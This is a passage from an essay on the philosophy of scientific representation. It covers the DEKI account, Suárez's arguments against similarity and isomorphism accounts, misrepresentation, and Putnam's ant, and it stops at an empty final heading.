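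They first explain how a system of pipes becomes an economy-representation at all. Someone has to give it an interpretation I, which pairs each relevant property of the vehicle with one economic property. For quantities, the interpretation also includes a function that converts the values. When Phillips explained the principle in 1950, he supposed that one cubic inch of water was equivalent to one hundred tons of a commodity. If x is the volume in cubic inches, the function is

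f(x) = 100x tons

so twelve cubic inches of water correspond to 1,200 tons. A model M is the vehicle together with its interpretation, written ⟨V, I⟩. The same pipes under another interpretation could model students moving through schools and universities.

M then represents T as Z if and only if four conditions hold.

1. Denotation: M denotes T, and in some cases parts of M also denote parts of T.
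2. Exemplification: M exemplifies Z-properties P₁, …, Pₙ. M needs to have these properties only under its interpretation, and the context must single them out and make them accessible to the user.
3. Keying-up: M comes with a key K that converts the properties P₁, …, Pₙ into properties Q₁, …, Qₘ, which may be the same or different.
4. Imputation: M imputes at least one of the properties Q₁, …, Qₘ to T.

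Guatemala's central bank bought one of the machines, but no public record shows how it used the machine. Frigg and Nguyen imagine the bank's economists in 1953 worrying that an American company would stop buying Guatemalan chicle gum. The four conditions apply as follows.

1. The economists let the machine denote the Guatemalan economy. The tank for foreign-owned balances and the pipe for income denote parts of that economy.
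2. They close the valve marked "exports". The flow marked "income" falls, water rises in the tank for surplus balances, and the graph marked "interest rates" falls. Under Phillips's interpretation, the machine now exemplifies a fall in income and interest rates after a fall in exports. It does not exemplify being made of Perspex or having a pump, because nobody is using those features to study an economy.
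3. The machine has a margin of error, so their key turns an exact interest rate into a range of 4 per cent on either side. A reading of 5 per cent becomes a range from 4.8 to 5.2 per cent.
4. They ascribe the result to Guatemala. Their hypothesis is that a loss of exports would reduce the country's income and bring its interest rate into that range.

The conditions allow the hypothesis to be false, since they require the economists to ascribe a property to Guatemala but do not require Guatemala to have it.

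DEKI contains a one-to-one mapping between properties of the machine and economic properties in general. It does not require Guatemala's economy to share a structure with the machine, so it is not a structural account, though the mapping may make it look like one. Nor does the key have to preserve likeness. On a world map with a scale of 1:20,000,000, the key converts 29 centimetres between Paris and New York into 5,800 kilometres, whereas the key to the London Underground map matches colours to railway lines. The key for a model ship in a water tank is harder to find, because water resistance does not grow in simple proportion to a ship's size.

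DEKI lets users choose the vehicle, the interpretation and the key, which might seem to make the results arbitrary. Frigg and Nguyen answer that these choices, once made, constrain the user. If a litre of water stands for a trillion pounds, three litres stand for three trillion, whether or not she expected that figure. This explains how a model can surprise its user, but it does not show that the surprising result is reliable information about the target. An economist with an absurd key could meet all four conditions. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that DEKI cannot separate justified inferences from unjustified ones. Frigg and Nguyen can reply that bad models are representations too, but then something outside the four conditions has to explain why scientists are right to trust the good ones.

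Other critics deny even that denotation is necessary. To avoid relying on it, Khalifa, Millson and Risjord propose that a model represents a target if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. Lorenzo Sartori doubts that they succeed, and his *Smugglers of reference* examines whether their account still relies on denotation. In the Guatemalan case, for example, the economists' questions must already be about Guatemala, and the account has to explain this without using denotation.

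DEKI relies openly on denotation but does not explain it. On Frigg and Nguyen's analysis, the machine denotes whatever the words "Guatemalan economy" denote. Philosophers of language disagree about how words do this. Followers of Frege and Russell hold that a name denotes whatever fits an associated description, while followers of Mill and Kripke hold that it denotes its bearer directly. Frigg and Nguyen take no side and allow that different models may acquire their denotation in different ways.

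## The argument from the logical properties of representation

The logical argument, which Suárez adopted from Goodman, starts from the fact that similarity, unlike denotation, is not one-way. It concerns three properties that a relation may have.

- A relation is reflexive if everything stands in it to itself. "Is the same age as" is reflexive, and "is taller than" is not.
- A relation is symmetric if, whenever a stands in it to b, b also stands in it to a. "Is a sibling of" is symmetric, and "is the mother of" is not.
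- A relation is transitive if, whenever a stands in it to b and b stands in it to c, a also stands in it to c. "Is taller than" is transitive. "Lives next door to" is not, since two people with a neighbour in common may live two doors apart.

Suárez holds that representation has none of these properties. In the argument from symmetry below, S is similarity, isomorphism or any other symmetric relation.

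1. Suppose that representation just is S, so that V represents T if and only if V stands in S to T.
2. S is symmetric.
3. The graph represents the bridge.
4. By 1 and 3, the graph stands in S to the bridge.
5. By 2 and 4, the bridge stands in S to the graph.
6. By 1 and 5, the bridge represents the graph.
7. But the bridge does not represent the graph, so the supposition in 1 is false.

If S is reflexive, the graph stands in S to itself, so by 1 it represents itself. But the graph does not represent itself.

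The argument needs only the premise that representation is not always symmetric, because one counterexample refutes a proposed constituent of representation. The stronger premise that it is never symmetric is probably false, since a painter could work on two canvases in turn until each was a picture of the other. Poznic (2016), in *Representation and Similarity*, points out that Suárez suggested the stronger claim in 2003 but did not argue for it.

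Suárez's choice of examples matters more, because a relation that is not symmetric in general can still be symmetric within a narrower group. Tom is Ann's brother and she is not his brother, but among boys "is a brother of" is symmetric. In 2003 Suárez used Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X, which represents the Pope but not itself, while the Pope does not represent the portrait. He assumed that scientific representation shares the logical properties of representation in general. A philosopher whose theory covers only scientific models could accept his points about the portrait and ask for a scientific example. Suárez used one in his 2010 survey, the graph and the bridge.

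### Which mappings have these properties

Isomorphism is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Take structures ⟨U, R⟩, ⟨U′, R′⟩ and ⟨U″, R″⟩, each with one binary relation. If f is an isomorphism from the first to the second, R(x, y) holds exactly when R′(f(x), f(y)) does.

- Reflexivity: let f send every object in U to itself. This identity map pairs the objects one to one, and R(x, y) holds exactly when R(x, y) holds, so every structure is isomorphic to itself.
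- Symmetry: let f be an isomorphism from the first structure to the second, and let g reverse it, sending each f(x) back to x. Every object in U′ is f(x) for exactly one x, so g also pairs the objects one to one. R′(f(x), f(y)) holds exactly when R(x, y) does, so g is an isomorphism from the second structure to the first.
- Transitivity: let f be an isomorphism from the first structure to the second, and h an isomorphism from the second to the third. Apply f and then h. R(x, y) holds exactly when R′(f(x), f(y)) does, and this holds exactly when R″(h(f(x)), h(f(y))) does. The composite map is therefore an isomorphism from the first structure to the third.

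In the railway example, the identity map sends each printed name to itself, so on the isomorphism account the list of stations represents itself. The reversed map sends each station to its name, so on this account the four stations also represent the list.

Partial isomorphism is also reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and the same proofs work if the mapping must preserve where a relation fails or remains open as well as where it holds. Embedding does better because it is not symmetric. A list of three medallists embeds in the finishing order of forty runners, but the order of forty runners does not embed in the list, which has too few names to give each runner a different one. Embedding is still transitive, because a part of a part is a part, and it is reflexive if a whole structure counts as a part of itself. A defender could remove reflexivity by requiring the representation to match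 only a proper part of its target, but then a complete list of the stations on a line would not represent those stations.

Homomorphism is reflexive and transitive for the same reasons as isomorphism, since the identity map is a homomorphism and composing two homomorphisms gives another. However, it is not symmetric. Suppose that Ana wins a race and Ben and Cleo tie for second place, but the results sheet lists Ana, Ben and Cleo one below another. Whenever one runner finished before another, the first runner's name stands above the second's, so mapping each runner to their name is a homomorphism from the race to the sheet. There is no homomorphism from the sheet to the race, because the name "Ben" stands below one name and above another, but no runner finished after one runner and before another.

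Replacing isomorphism with homomorphism helps the structural theorist less than she might hope. Every isomorphism is also a homomorphism, and so is its inverse. If a list matches its stations exactly, there are homomorphisms in both directions, so an account based on homomorphism still implies that the stations represent the list. The derivation only needs S to hold in both directions between one vehicle and one target, even if S is not symmetric in general.

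### The graph, the bridge and the city

Suárez argues that representation is not transitive. The graph represents the bridge, and the bridge represents Edinburgh as its emblem, but the graph does not represent Edinburgh.

The second link is the weak point. An emblem can stand for a city without helping anyone to learn about it, and Suárez says that the graph, used as an arbitrary sign for Edinburgh, would convey no useful information about it. A structural theorist can reply that her account was never meant for emblems. *Varieties of Representation* (2016) distinguishes four kinds of representation and argues that one of them, intentional representation, lacks all three properties. The distinction matters to the reply because a chain that changes from one kind to another halfway along would not show that any single kind fails to be transitive.

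A chain without this fault is easy to build. Suppose a technician draws the pipes of the Phillips-Newlyn machine so that a colleague can repair it. The drawing represents the machine, and the machine represents Guatemala's economy, but the drawing does not represent the economy because it is used only to show where the pipes go.

But even this chain may not refute the isomorphism account. A physical object can have more than one structure, as in the methane example. The technician's drawing may match the layout of the machine's pipes, while the economy matches the way the machine's flows change when someone closes a valve. Two isomorphisms combine only if the second starts from the structure at which the first ends. So although isomorphism is transitive among structures, sharing a structure need not be transitive among bridges, machines and economies.

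Similarity need not be transitive either. Weisberg's green square has the same shape as the red square, and the red square has the same colour as the red circle, but the green square and the red circle share neither. Suárez accepts this in the 2010 survey and bases his case against similarity on reflexivity and symmetry. The argument against isomorphism is also more secure when it relies on these two properties.

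### Can similarity be asymmetric?

A defender of similarity may deny step 2. Participants in Tversky's studies judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Poznic adds an example from Roman Polanski's film Rosemary's Baby, in which the baby's father is the devil. The baby may well be similar to the devil, but it sounds wrong to say that the devil is similar to the baby. Poznic mentions two ways to resist such examples. The asymmetry may come from another relation, perhaps a causal one, since the child gets its features from its father. Or similarity may, strictly speaking, be symmetric, while some uses of the word are directional.

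Neither of these replies works against Tversky's formula, which allows similarity to be asymmetric by definition. Suppose that a model M and a target T share four features, that the model has one further feature, and that the target has six. Let f count features, and let θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Then

s(M,T) = 4 − 0.8(1) − 0.2(6) = 2.0

s(T,M) = 4 − 0.8(6) − 0.2(1) = −1.0

If one thing represents another whenever its score is at least 1, the model represents the target and the target does not represent the model. The account gives the right answer in both directions without mentioning a user.

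It gives this answer for the wrong reason, however. Subtracting the second score from the first shows where the asymmetry comes from:

s(M,T) − s(T,M) = (α − β)(f(T−M) − f(M−T)) = 0.6 × (6 − 1) = 3

The difference between the two scores depends only on the weights and on how many features each object has that the other lacks. If α is greater than β, the comparison that starts from the object with fewer features of its own always scores higher. That suits a sparse model of a complicated target, but some vehicles are richer than what they represent. In one of Suárez's examples, a spiral staircase represents the mechanics of a spring. If the staircase has six features that the spring lacks and the spring has one that the staircase lacks, the account wrongly implies that the spring represents the staircase. Reversing the weights would correct this case but give the wrong result for the sparse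 model. The defender could choose the weights or features separately for each pair, but she would already have to know which object was the vehicle.

When each object has the same number of features that the other lacks, the difference is zero whatever the weights. Two prints of the engineer's graph have no relevant features that differ, so they get the highest possible score in both directions. On this account, if either print represents anything, each represents the other. Weisberg's ratio in its simplest form has equal weights and is symmetric for every pair. In the example above, it is 4/11 whether the comparison starts from the model or the target.

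The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reflexivity is a further problem. An object shares all its features with itself, so nothing is subtracted when it is compared with itself. The model in the example has five features and scores 5 against itself, but only 2.0 against its target. Any threshold low enough for the model to represent its target therefore makes it represent itself too. The same holds for every choice of weights, because an object shares at least as many features with itself as with anything else.

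A defender could add that V and T must be different objects. This would remove the unwanted result, but it would rule out self-representation by stipulation, and it would not solve the problem of the two prints, which are different objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) reports that Goodman raised this sort of case, observing that many pictures resemble copies of themselves more closely than they resemble their subjects, but do not represent the copies.

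### Why denotation passes

The name "Ashby" denotes a station, but the station does not denote the name, and the name does not denote itself, so denotation is neither symmetric nor reflexive. It is not transitive either. If "Ashby" is the first name on a list, the phrase "the first name on the list" denotes the name, and the name denotes the station, but the phrase does not denote the station.

Denotation is occasionally mutual. In Goodman and Elgin's wide sense, "red" denotes each red thing. In the same sense, "noun" denotes the word "word", because "word" is a noun, and "word" denotes the word "noun", because "noun" is a word. "Word" also denotes itself. These results depend on what the particular words mean, since no general rule makes denotation mutual or reflexive. Denotation is therefore consistent with the argument's modest premise, that representation is not always symmetric, and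 it also allows for the case of the painter with two canvases.

Denotation passes because whatever establishes it treats the two things differently. Parents who name a child make the name stand for the child without making the child stand for the name. Likewise, someone who stipulates, as Callender and Cohen allow, that a salt shaker represents Madagascar has not stipulated that Madagascar represents the salt shaker. Suárez grants that Hughes's requirement of denotation accounts for what he calls representational force, a vehicle's capacity to lead a competent user to its target. Similarity and isomorphism, by contrast, depend on the features or structure the two things share, which are the same whichever thing comes first.

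Passing the test gives a theory of representation only weak support. "Admires" passes too, since people do not always admire themselves, their admirers, or everyone their heroes admire, yet nobody thinks that representation is admiration. A relation can also have a direction without a user, as causation does when fire causes smoke. Charles Peirce, an early theorist of signs, classed smoke as an index of fire, a sign causally connected to its object, although he thought that a sign also requires an interpretation. A naturalist can therefore look to causation for the direction that similarity lacks. The logical argument counts against similarity and isomorphism as complete theories of representation, but it does not refute naturalism.

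### Necessary but not sufficient

The false conclusion in step 6 depends on the claim that S is sufficient for representation, since only sufficiency leads from the bridge's standing in S to the graph to its representing the graph. Necessity leads only to step 4, that the graph stands in S to the bridge, and a defender of similarity is happy to accept that. She can therefore give up sufficiency and hold that V represents T if and only if

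S(V,T) and D(V,T)

where D is some relation with a direction. Similarity still holds from the bridge to the graph, but D does not, so the bridge does not represent the graph. D might be denotation, a causal connection, or a user's decision. Poznic draws this conclusion from the argument. He thinks it shows that similarity is not sufficient, and he goes on to defend the claim that a vehicle represents a target only if the two are similar in relevant respects and to a specific degree. Suárez himself considered versions of the similarity and isomorphism accounts with an extra clause, and allowed that the logical argument might lose its force against them.

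A symmetric relation can be part of the explanation of a non-symmetric one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the word "now", which refers to the time at which someone uses it, although the time does not refer to the word. We explain which time the word refers to by saying that the two are simultaneous, and simultaneity is reflexive and symmetric.

Some defenders of resemblance and structural accounts use resemblance or structure to explain only part of representation. John Hyman, who defends a resemblance theory of pictures, separates whom a portrait is of from how it presents that person. Kramskoy's portrait of 1873 shows Tolstoy seated and dark-haired, and Repin's of 1901 shows him standing and grey-haired. On Hyman's theory, the shapes and colours on a canvas determine how it presents its subject, through exact resemblances of shape and colour, while the artist's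 intention normally determines that the subject is Tolstoy. *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (Bartels 2006) makes a similar division for structural accounts, on which homomorphism determines only what a vehicle could represent, or its content, and a separate intentional or causal mechanism determines its actual target. The list of stations may then be homomorphic to itself without representing itself, because no such mechanism makes the list its own target.

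Once D is added, the mapping is only one part of what constitutes representation. If D already picks out the target, the defender has to explain why S must hold too. She can point to surrogative reasoning, since a vehicle with nothing in common with its target would seem to be a poor guide to it. But a poor guide may still be a representation. The logical argument cannot settle whether it is, because the bridge would fail to represent the graph whether or not every vehicle resembled its target.

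## The argument from misrepresentation

A map that puts two towns in the wrong order is still a map of those towns. Anyone who thinks representation requires similarity or shared structure has to explain how this is possible, because the map doesn't match the land in some of the ways their theory requires.

Suárez divides misrepresentation into mistargeting, in which someone takes a vehicle to represent a thing that is not its target, and inaccuracy, in which the vehicle has the right target but represents it incorrectly. Poznic points out that mistargeting counts against the claim that similarity or isomorphism is sufficient for representation, while inaccuracy counts against the claim that either is necessary. A philosopher who has already given up sufficiency in response to the logical argument therefore needs to answer only the objection from inaccuracy.

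### The wrong target

Suárez illustrates mistargeting with Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X. Suppose that a man unconnected to the Pope happens to look like the figure on the canvas, and a friend of his takes the portrait to be of him. The friend is mistaken, but she is right according to the bare similarity account, because the canvas is similar to the man and so represents him. Raising the required degree of similarity does not help, since the man may look more like the painted figure than the Pope did.

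A parallel case for isomorphism involves an equation that fits a process it was not about. A class handout, the University of Pittsburgh's *Suarez*, lists Brownian motion, the irregular movement of small particles in a fluid, as the counterexample here. A simple case of this sort uses the diffusion equation

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the concentration of dye at position x and time t in a narrow tube of still water, and D measures how quickly the dye spreads. If u is temperature instead, and D measures how quickly heat spreads, the same equation fits an insulated metal rod. Suppose that a physicist writes the equation down for the dye, and a student who finds the page takes it to be about a rod. If the temperatures in some rod match a solution of the equation, the isomorphism account implies that the student is right.

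Physicists often use one equation for many systems, so one might answer that the equation represents both processes. The student could adopt it for the rod, and it would then represent the rod for her. But her original belief was about what the physicist's page represented, and that belief was false. The equation matches the rod equally well whether she makes this mistake or knowingly puts the equation to a new use, so the match cannot distinguish the two cases. Pero and Suárez, in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, attribute the difference to the practice of building models, which gives a model its target. A user who lacks information or competence may then apply the model to something else.

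Mistargeting is an odd kind of misrepresentation, because the portrait does not represent the man at all. By "misrepresentation", philosophers of science usually mean an incorrect representation. Poznic explains the difference with a distinction he finds in Bartels and Robert Cummins between reference, which provides the target, and content. The friend is wrong about what the portrait refers to. In most scientific cases, the vehicle refers to the right thing but its content is incorrect.

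### Newtonian planets

Suárez's example of inaccuracy is Newtonian mechanics applied to the solar system without relativistic corrections. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) per century more than Newtonian theory predicts. According to Einstein Online's *Step by step from Newton to Einstein*, errors in the predicted orbits are very small at first and grow with time. The predictions remain compatible with observation over long stretches of an orbit in the solar system, but only over periods much shorter than a single orbit for a binary pulsar. Despite these errors, a Newtonian model of either system is still a model of that system.

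Suárez grants that similarity accounts can deal with some inaccurate models. A model of a body sliding down a frictionless plane leaves out a property of real slopes but shares others with them. The Newtonian model of the planets is different because it has the right properties, such as position and speed, with slightly wrong values. The similarity account therefore needs a limit on how far the values can diverge, and Suárez objects that it does not provide one.

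The isomorphism account has more trouble with misrepresentation. If the structure of the solar system includes the exact position of each planet at each time, the Newtonian model does not match it and so does not represent it. If the structure includes only coarser relations, such as Mercury being closer to the Sun than Venus, the match is perfect and the account leaves out the model's error about Mercury's orbit. Pero and Suárez trace the difficulty to the fact that the match is supposed to make a vehicle both a representation and an accurate one.

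### A misdrawn map

Suppose town A lies north of town B, and B lies north of town C. A careless mapmaker prints three labelled dots in a column, with b at the top, a in the middle and c at the bottom. Among the towns, "is north of" holds from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. On the map, "is above" holds from b to a, from a to c and from b to c.

The labels pair a with A, b with B and c with C. Under this pairing the map does not match the land, because b is above a but B is not north of A. If representation requires the intended pairing to be an isomorphism, the map does not represent the land.

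However, two structures are isomorphic if at least one pairing preserves their relations. If we pair b with A, a with B and c with C, one dot is above another exactly when the first dot's town is north of the second's, so the map is isomorphic to the land and counts as accurate. In fact, no column of three dots could count as inaccurate, because whichever of the six possible orders the dots come in, we can match them from top to bottom with the towns from north to south.

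The map misrepresents the land, but neither version of the account implies that it does. Adding more detail does not help. Suppose A is the only town with a harbour, and the map correctly shows a harbour only at a. The second pairing now fails, because it matches b, which has no harbour symbol, with A. No other pairing preserves both the order and the harbour. The map therefore goes from counting as an accurate representation to counting as no representation at all, although its only error is the one it had before.

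We get the right verdict if we settle which dot stands for which town before we compare the relations. The map correctly shows that A and B are both north of C, but it gets the relation between A and B wrong. Comparing the structures lets us describe this error precisely, but only if we already know what the dots stand for.

A structural theorist may answer that the map is isomorphic, under the intended pairing, to a possible arrangement in which B lies north of A. The map misrepresents the land because the towns are not arranged that way. This is a good explanation of what the map gets wrong, and false sentences need a similar one. *Images, Intentionality and Inexistence* argues that misrepresentation is part of the general problem of how anything can be about something else, not a special objection to the idea that pictures resemble what they depict. But the isomorphism does not explain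 why the possible arrangement is one of A, B and C, since any other three towns could be arranged in the same order.

### Margins of error

Poznic answers the Newtonian example with a proposal from Giere. If a model predicts the value X for some quantity, we can attach a margin of error Δ and ask whether the real value lies in the range X ± Δ. The margin specifies how similar the model and its target have to be.

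He supports this with Paul Teller's distinction between precision and accuracy. Suppose a woman is exactly 1.81523 metres tall. The claim that she is 1.80 metres tall is not precise, but it is accurate enough for someone who only needs the first two digits. For someone who needs three digits, that claim is false, though less inaccurate than a claim of 1.90, and the right figure is 1.82. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics can be accurate enough for many purposes without being exactly right. Poznic concedes that a naturalist who wants to leave users out cannot give this reply, because the number of digits required depends on what somebody wants to know.

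Margins of error explain how an imperfect model can be good enough, but they are less helpful for explaining a model that is not. Suppose that astronomers accept an error of 60 arcseconds per century in the turning of Mercury's orbit, and later reduce the limit to 10. The Newtonian model meets the first limit but not the second. If a model represents its target only when it meets the required degree of similarity, as Poznic holds, then the Newtonian model stopped representing Mercury's orbit when the astronomers reduced the limit. It would be more natural to say that the model still represents the orbit but is no longer accurate enough for them.

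Poznic could avoid this result by setting a low threshold for representation and a higher one for accuracy. The six possible orders of the dots, with the labels fixed, show how low the first threshold would have to be. One order gets all three comparisons between towns right, two get two right, two get one right, and the upside-down map, with c at the top and a at the bottom, gets none right. If one correct comparison is enough for representation, five of the maps represent the land and the upside-down map does not, even though it is more wrong about those towns than any of the others.

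The upside-down map does resemble the land in other ways, since it has the right number of towns and puts B between the other two. If that is enough, the map represents the land. But a map of three quite different towns would share these similarities, so they do little to explain why this map is of A, B and C.

Niiniluoto (2020) uses truthlikeness, roughly how close a claim is to the truth, to clarify misrepresentation. This allows for degrees of error without needing a threshold below which a claim is about nothing. But it assumes we know what the claim is about. For example, we can ask how close a prediction comes to the truth about Mercury only if the prediction is about Mercury.

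### Omission and distortion

In 2011, Bueno and French addressed Suárez's arguments as challenges to their own formal account. They favour partial isomorphism, which works well for incomplete representations, such as a results sheet that leaves the order of two runners open when the judges have not decided it.

The misdrawn map definitely shows b above a, and B is definitely not north of A, so the intended pairing is not a partial isomorphism. A structural theorist could make the remaining relations match by treating the order of A and B as open in both structures. But the structures would then leave out the mistake, because drivers will read a definite order off the map and act on it.

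Idealised models raise the same problem. Frigg points out that many misrepresentations, unlike models of the ether, are not mistakes, because the scientist knows that her assumptions are false. A physicist who ignores friction may be leaving it out of her model, and a partial structure can record the omission. If she instead sets friction to zero, the model has a definite value that differs from the real one. The frictionless plane can be read either way, although Suárez classes it as an incomplete representation. Partial isomorphism suits the first reading. On the second, the model distorts the slope, because both structures specify the friction but give it different values.

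### Bartels's reply

Bartels can allow for distortion because, on his account, homomorphism determines only what a vehicle could represent, while a separate mechanism picks its actual target. The vehicle represents the target correctly if the target is among the things it could represent, and misrepresents it otherwise.

Pero and Suárez illustrate this with a case like the following. Let V be a vehicle and T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄ be possible targets, of which only T₁ and T₂ have the required homomorphism to V. If the mechanism picks T₃, then V misrepresents T₃ and does not represent T₄ at all, a distinction the isomorphism account could not draw.

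They object that the mechanism distinguishes T₃, which V misrepresents, from T₄, which V does not represent, without relying on the homomorphism. Both lack the required mapping to V, and they differ only because the mechanism has picked out T₃. So a homomorphism is not necessary for representation, since V represents T₃ without one, though incorrectly.

Bartels could reply that homomorphism need not hold when V is wrong, since he describes it as "the necessary condition of correct actual representation". Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, similarly argues that a transfer of structure from target to vehicle is necessary, though not sufficient, for a representation to succeed and be correct. But this reply turns the structural account into a theory of accuracy. It also conflicts with Bartels's statement, quoted by Pero and Suárez, that a vehicle represents a target only if it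 is a homomorphic image of that target. If that were true, V could not misrepresent T₃.

Pero and Suárez also argue that Bartels cannot account for mistargeting. Suppose the mechanism picks T₁ and someone believes that V represents T₂. Both targets have the required mapping to V, so no fact about structure makes the belief false. This is a serious objection to a purely structural theory, but it is weaker against Bartels, who can say that the belief is false because the mechanism picked T₁.

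The misdrawn map reveals a different gap in his account. The function that sends A to b, B to a and C to c is a homomorphism from the land to the map, so the land is among the things the map could represent. If the mapmaker picks the land as his target, the account implies that the map represents it correctly. To avoid this result, the mechanism must both pick a target and determine which dot goes with which town, which the labels do in this example.

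### Three kinds of inaccuracy

Pero and Suárez then ask whether a homomorphism can hold between a target and an inaccurate model of it. Let f be a mapping from target to vehicle, and let a stand for one or more objects in the target. Let R be a property or relation in the target, and R′ its counterpart in the vehicle. They distinguish three kinds of inaccuracy.

- Abstraction: the target has a feature that the vehicle lacks, so R(a) holds but R′(f(a)) does not.
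- Pretence: the vehicle has a feature that the target lacks, so R′(f(a)) holds but R(a) does not.
- Simulation: the vehicle abstracts from one feature of some objects and pretends that the same objects have another.

Pero and Suárez use Hesse's billiard-ball model of a gas as their example. Hesse called the properties that the balls share with gas molecules the positive analogy, those that the molecules lack the negative analogy, and those still in doubt the neutral analogy. Pero and Suárez add the properties of the gas that the balls lack, such as free expansion (a gas spreading irreversibly into empty space) and viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flow).

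Pero and Suárez find support for this addition in Norman Campbell's discussion of the model, which Hesse had drawn on. Campbell wrote of a large number of very small elastic bodies in a cubical box, and never mentioned billiard balls. He observed that the theory makes the viscosity of a gas depend on the size and shape of its container, whereas in experiments the viscosity of a given gas depends only on its density and temperature. They class this as simulation, because the model replaces the factors that matter with others.

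Bartels's definition of a homomorphism includes the following two conditions.

- Completeness: if R(a) holds in the target, then R′(f(a)) holds in the vehicle.
- Faithfulness: if R′(f(a)) holds in the vehicle, then R(a) holds in the target.

Bartels also requires every object in the vehicle to correspond to something in the target. Mathematicians ordinarily require only completeness for a homomorphism, so Pero and Suárez call his stronger mapping an epimorphism. Abstraction is the case in which R(a) holds and R′(f(a)) does not, so completeness rules it out by definition. Faithfulness rules out pretence in the same way.

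Bartels therefore proposes weakening the conditions. In the weaker version of faithfulness, several objects in the target may correspond to one object in the vehicle, and only some of them need to have the feature in question. For example, suppose a fast-moving ball stands for two molecules, of which only the first moves fast. The model misrepresents the second molecule as fast, and the weaker condition allows this. Bartels also considers weakening completeness, so that the mapping may fail to preserve some or even all of the target's relations. Pero and Suárez reply that a mapping that need not preserve anything is not a homomorphism of any kind. Setting that proposal aside, they reach these results.

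| Mapping from target to vehicle | Abstraction | Pretence | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary homomorphism | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Bartels's homomorphism | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Bartels's homomorphism with weaker faithfulness | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Isomorphism | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Pero and Suárez hold that most, if not all, scientific models abstract, so on their view none of these mappings is necessary for scientific representation. The misdrawn map fails too, because under the intended pairing it both abstracts (A is north of B, but a is not above b) and pretends (b is above a, but B is not north of A).

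The results follow from the definitions, but the definition of abstraction covers two situations. R′(f(a)) can fail to hold because the model implies that the feature is absent, or because the model has nothing to do with it. In the second situation, a structural theorist can leave the feature out of the structure she compares with the model. The mapping may then preserve all the remaining relations, which would make it a homomorphism in the full sense. Pero and Suárez's result therefore does not show that she cannot deal with mere omission.

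Their examples of pretence also vary in strength. Billiard balls are shiny, but a physicist who uses them to think about a gas does not conclude that molecules are shiny. She could remove shininess from the model without losing anything. Pero and Suárez reply that we must already know which properties are misleading before we can remove them, so removing them cannot explain how the analogy works. That is a fair point about the neutral analogy, but not about colour and shininess, which nobody expects to find in a molecule.

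Campbell's example is harder for the structural theorist. A physicist who works out the viscosity of a gas from the model reaches a definite but false conclusion. If we remove viscosity from the structure, we may restore the mapping, but we can no longer describe what the model got wrong. If we keep it, the model lacks the mapping that was supposed to make it represent the gas.

### Denotation and error

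A theory based on denotation can explain mistakes about a representation's target. The portrait denotes Innocent X, even if another man resembles it, so his friend is wrong about what it denotes when she thinks it is a portrait of him. If she instead decided to use it to show a tailor what the man looks like, then on Callender and Cohen's view it would represent him for her, and she would not be making a mistake. Their view therefore depends on the distinction between believing that a vehicle has a certain target and giving it that target.

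Inaccuracy is harder for a denotation account to explain. Suárez imagines stipulating that "Nixon" will name the current president of the United States. The name then has a target, but it cannot be inaccurate. A sentence such as "Nixon is tall" can be false, but only because it adds a predicate to the name. If representation were only denotation, a vehicle could have the right target and be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

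Giving each part of a vehicle its own target is not quite enough either. In another of Suárez's examples, two pens stand for ships and a sheet of paper stands for the sea. Laying one pen across the other misrepresents the ships as colliding only if contact between the pens stands for contact between the ships, and what each object denotes does not settle whether it does. Similarly, the dots on the misdrawn map denote the right towns, but the map is wrong only because a higher position on the page stands for a more northerly one.

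Callender and Cohen can explain inaccuracy by letting people attach a whole fact to a vehicle, as Revere and his friend did with the lanterns. The DEKI account can explain it through imputation. Neither view requires the vehicle to match its target.

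## Why the proposed relations are not sufficient

The portrait of Innocent X resembles a man it does not represent, but it does represent someone. The non-sufficiency argument is based on the idea that many things resemble each other although neither represents anything. Two pebbles on a beach can have the same size, shape and colour, but nobody would call one a model of the other.

The simplest version of the argument is Goodman's remark that any two things share some property. Quine (1969) observes that things go together into sets in every combination, so any two things are both members of any number of sets. Suppose that belonging to a given set counts as a property, and that the world contains only ten objects, including the engineer's graph, the Forth Rail Bridge and a teapot. A set that contains both the graph and the bridge may include or leave out each of the other eight objects,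 so there are 2⁸ = 256 such sets. The graph therefore shares 256 properties with the bridge, and the same number with the teapot.

Blumson (2019) notes that a standard solution is to distinguish natural properties from unnatural ones. Having a certain shape might be a natural property, but belonging to the set containing the graph, the teapot and the moon is not. Giere's respects and degrees restrict similarity in a comparable way for scientific models. Either restriction can exclude the teapot, but a similarity theorist also needs the remaining similarities to be enough for representation.

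### Putnam's ant

In *Brains in a vat* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagines an ant crawling on a patch of sand. By chance, the line it traces looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expects most people to say, after a little reflection, that the ant has not drawn a picture of Churchill. It has never seen him, or even a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict him. We can see the line as a picture of Churchill, but in itself it does not represent one thing rather than another.

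The ant's line is a harder case for a similarity theorist than the teapot, because it resembles Churchill in the respects that matter for a caricature. Requiring more similarity does not solve the problem. If a cartoonist published a line of exactly the same shape as a caricature of Churchill, it would represent him, although it would look no more like him than the ant's line does. A directional measure of similarity such as Tversky's does not solve it either, because, as Frigg and Nguyen point out, North Korea does not represent China however similar to China people judge it to be.

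Frigg and Nguyen blame accidental similarity both here and in the case of the portrait, since the ant's line happens to look like Churchill and the man happens to look like the painted Pope. A naturalist might therefore require that the resemblance not be accidental. Putnam himself holds that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* puts it. A photograph of Churchill would meet a causal condition like this because light from his face helped to produce it, but the ant's line would not.

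Similarity and a causal connection are not sufficient for representation, even together. A daughter may look like her mother because she inherited her mother's features, but she is not a picture of her mother. A naturalist who requires an "appropriate" causal connection therefore has to explain why the connection between a face and a photograph qualifies and the one between a mother and a daughter does not. She cannot say that only the first produces representations, since that is what she set out to explain.

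### One equation, two systems

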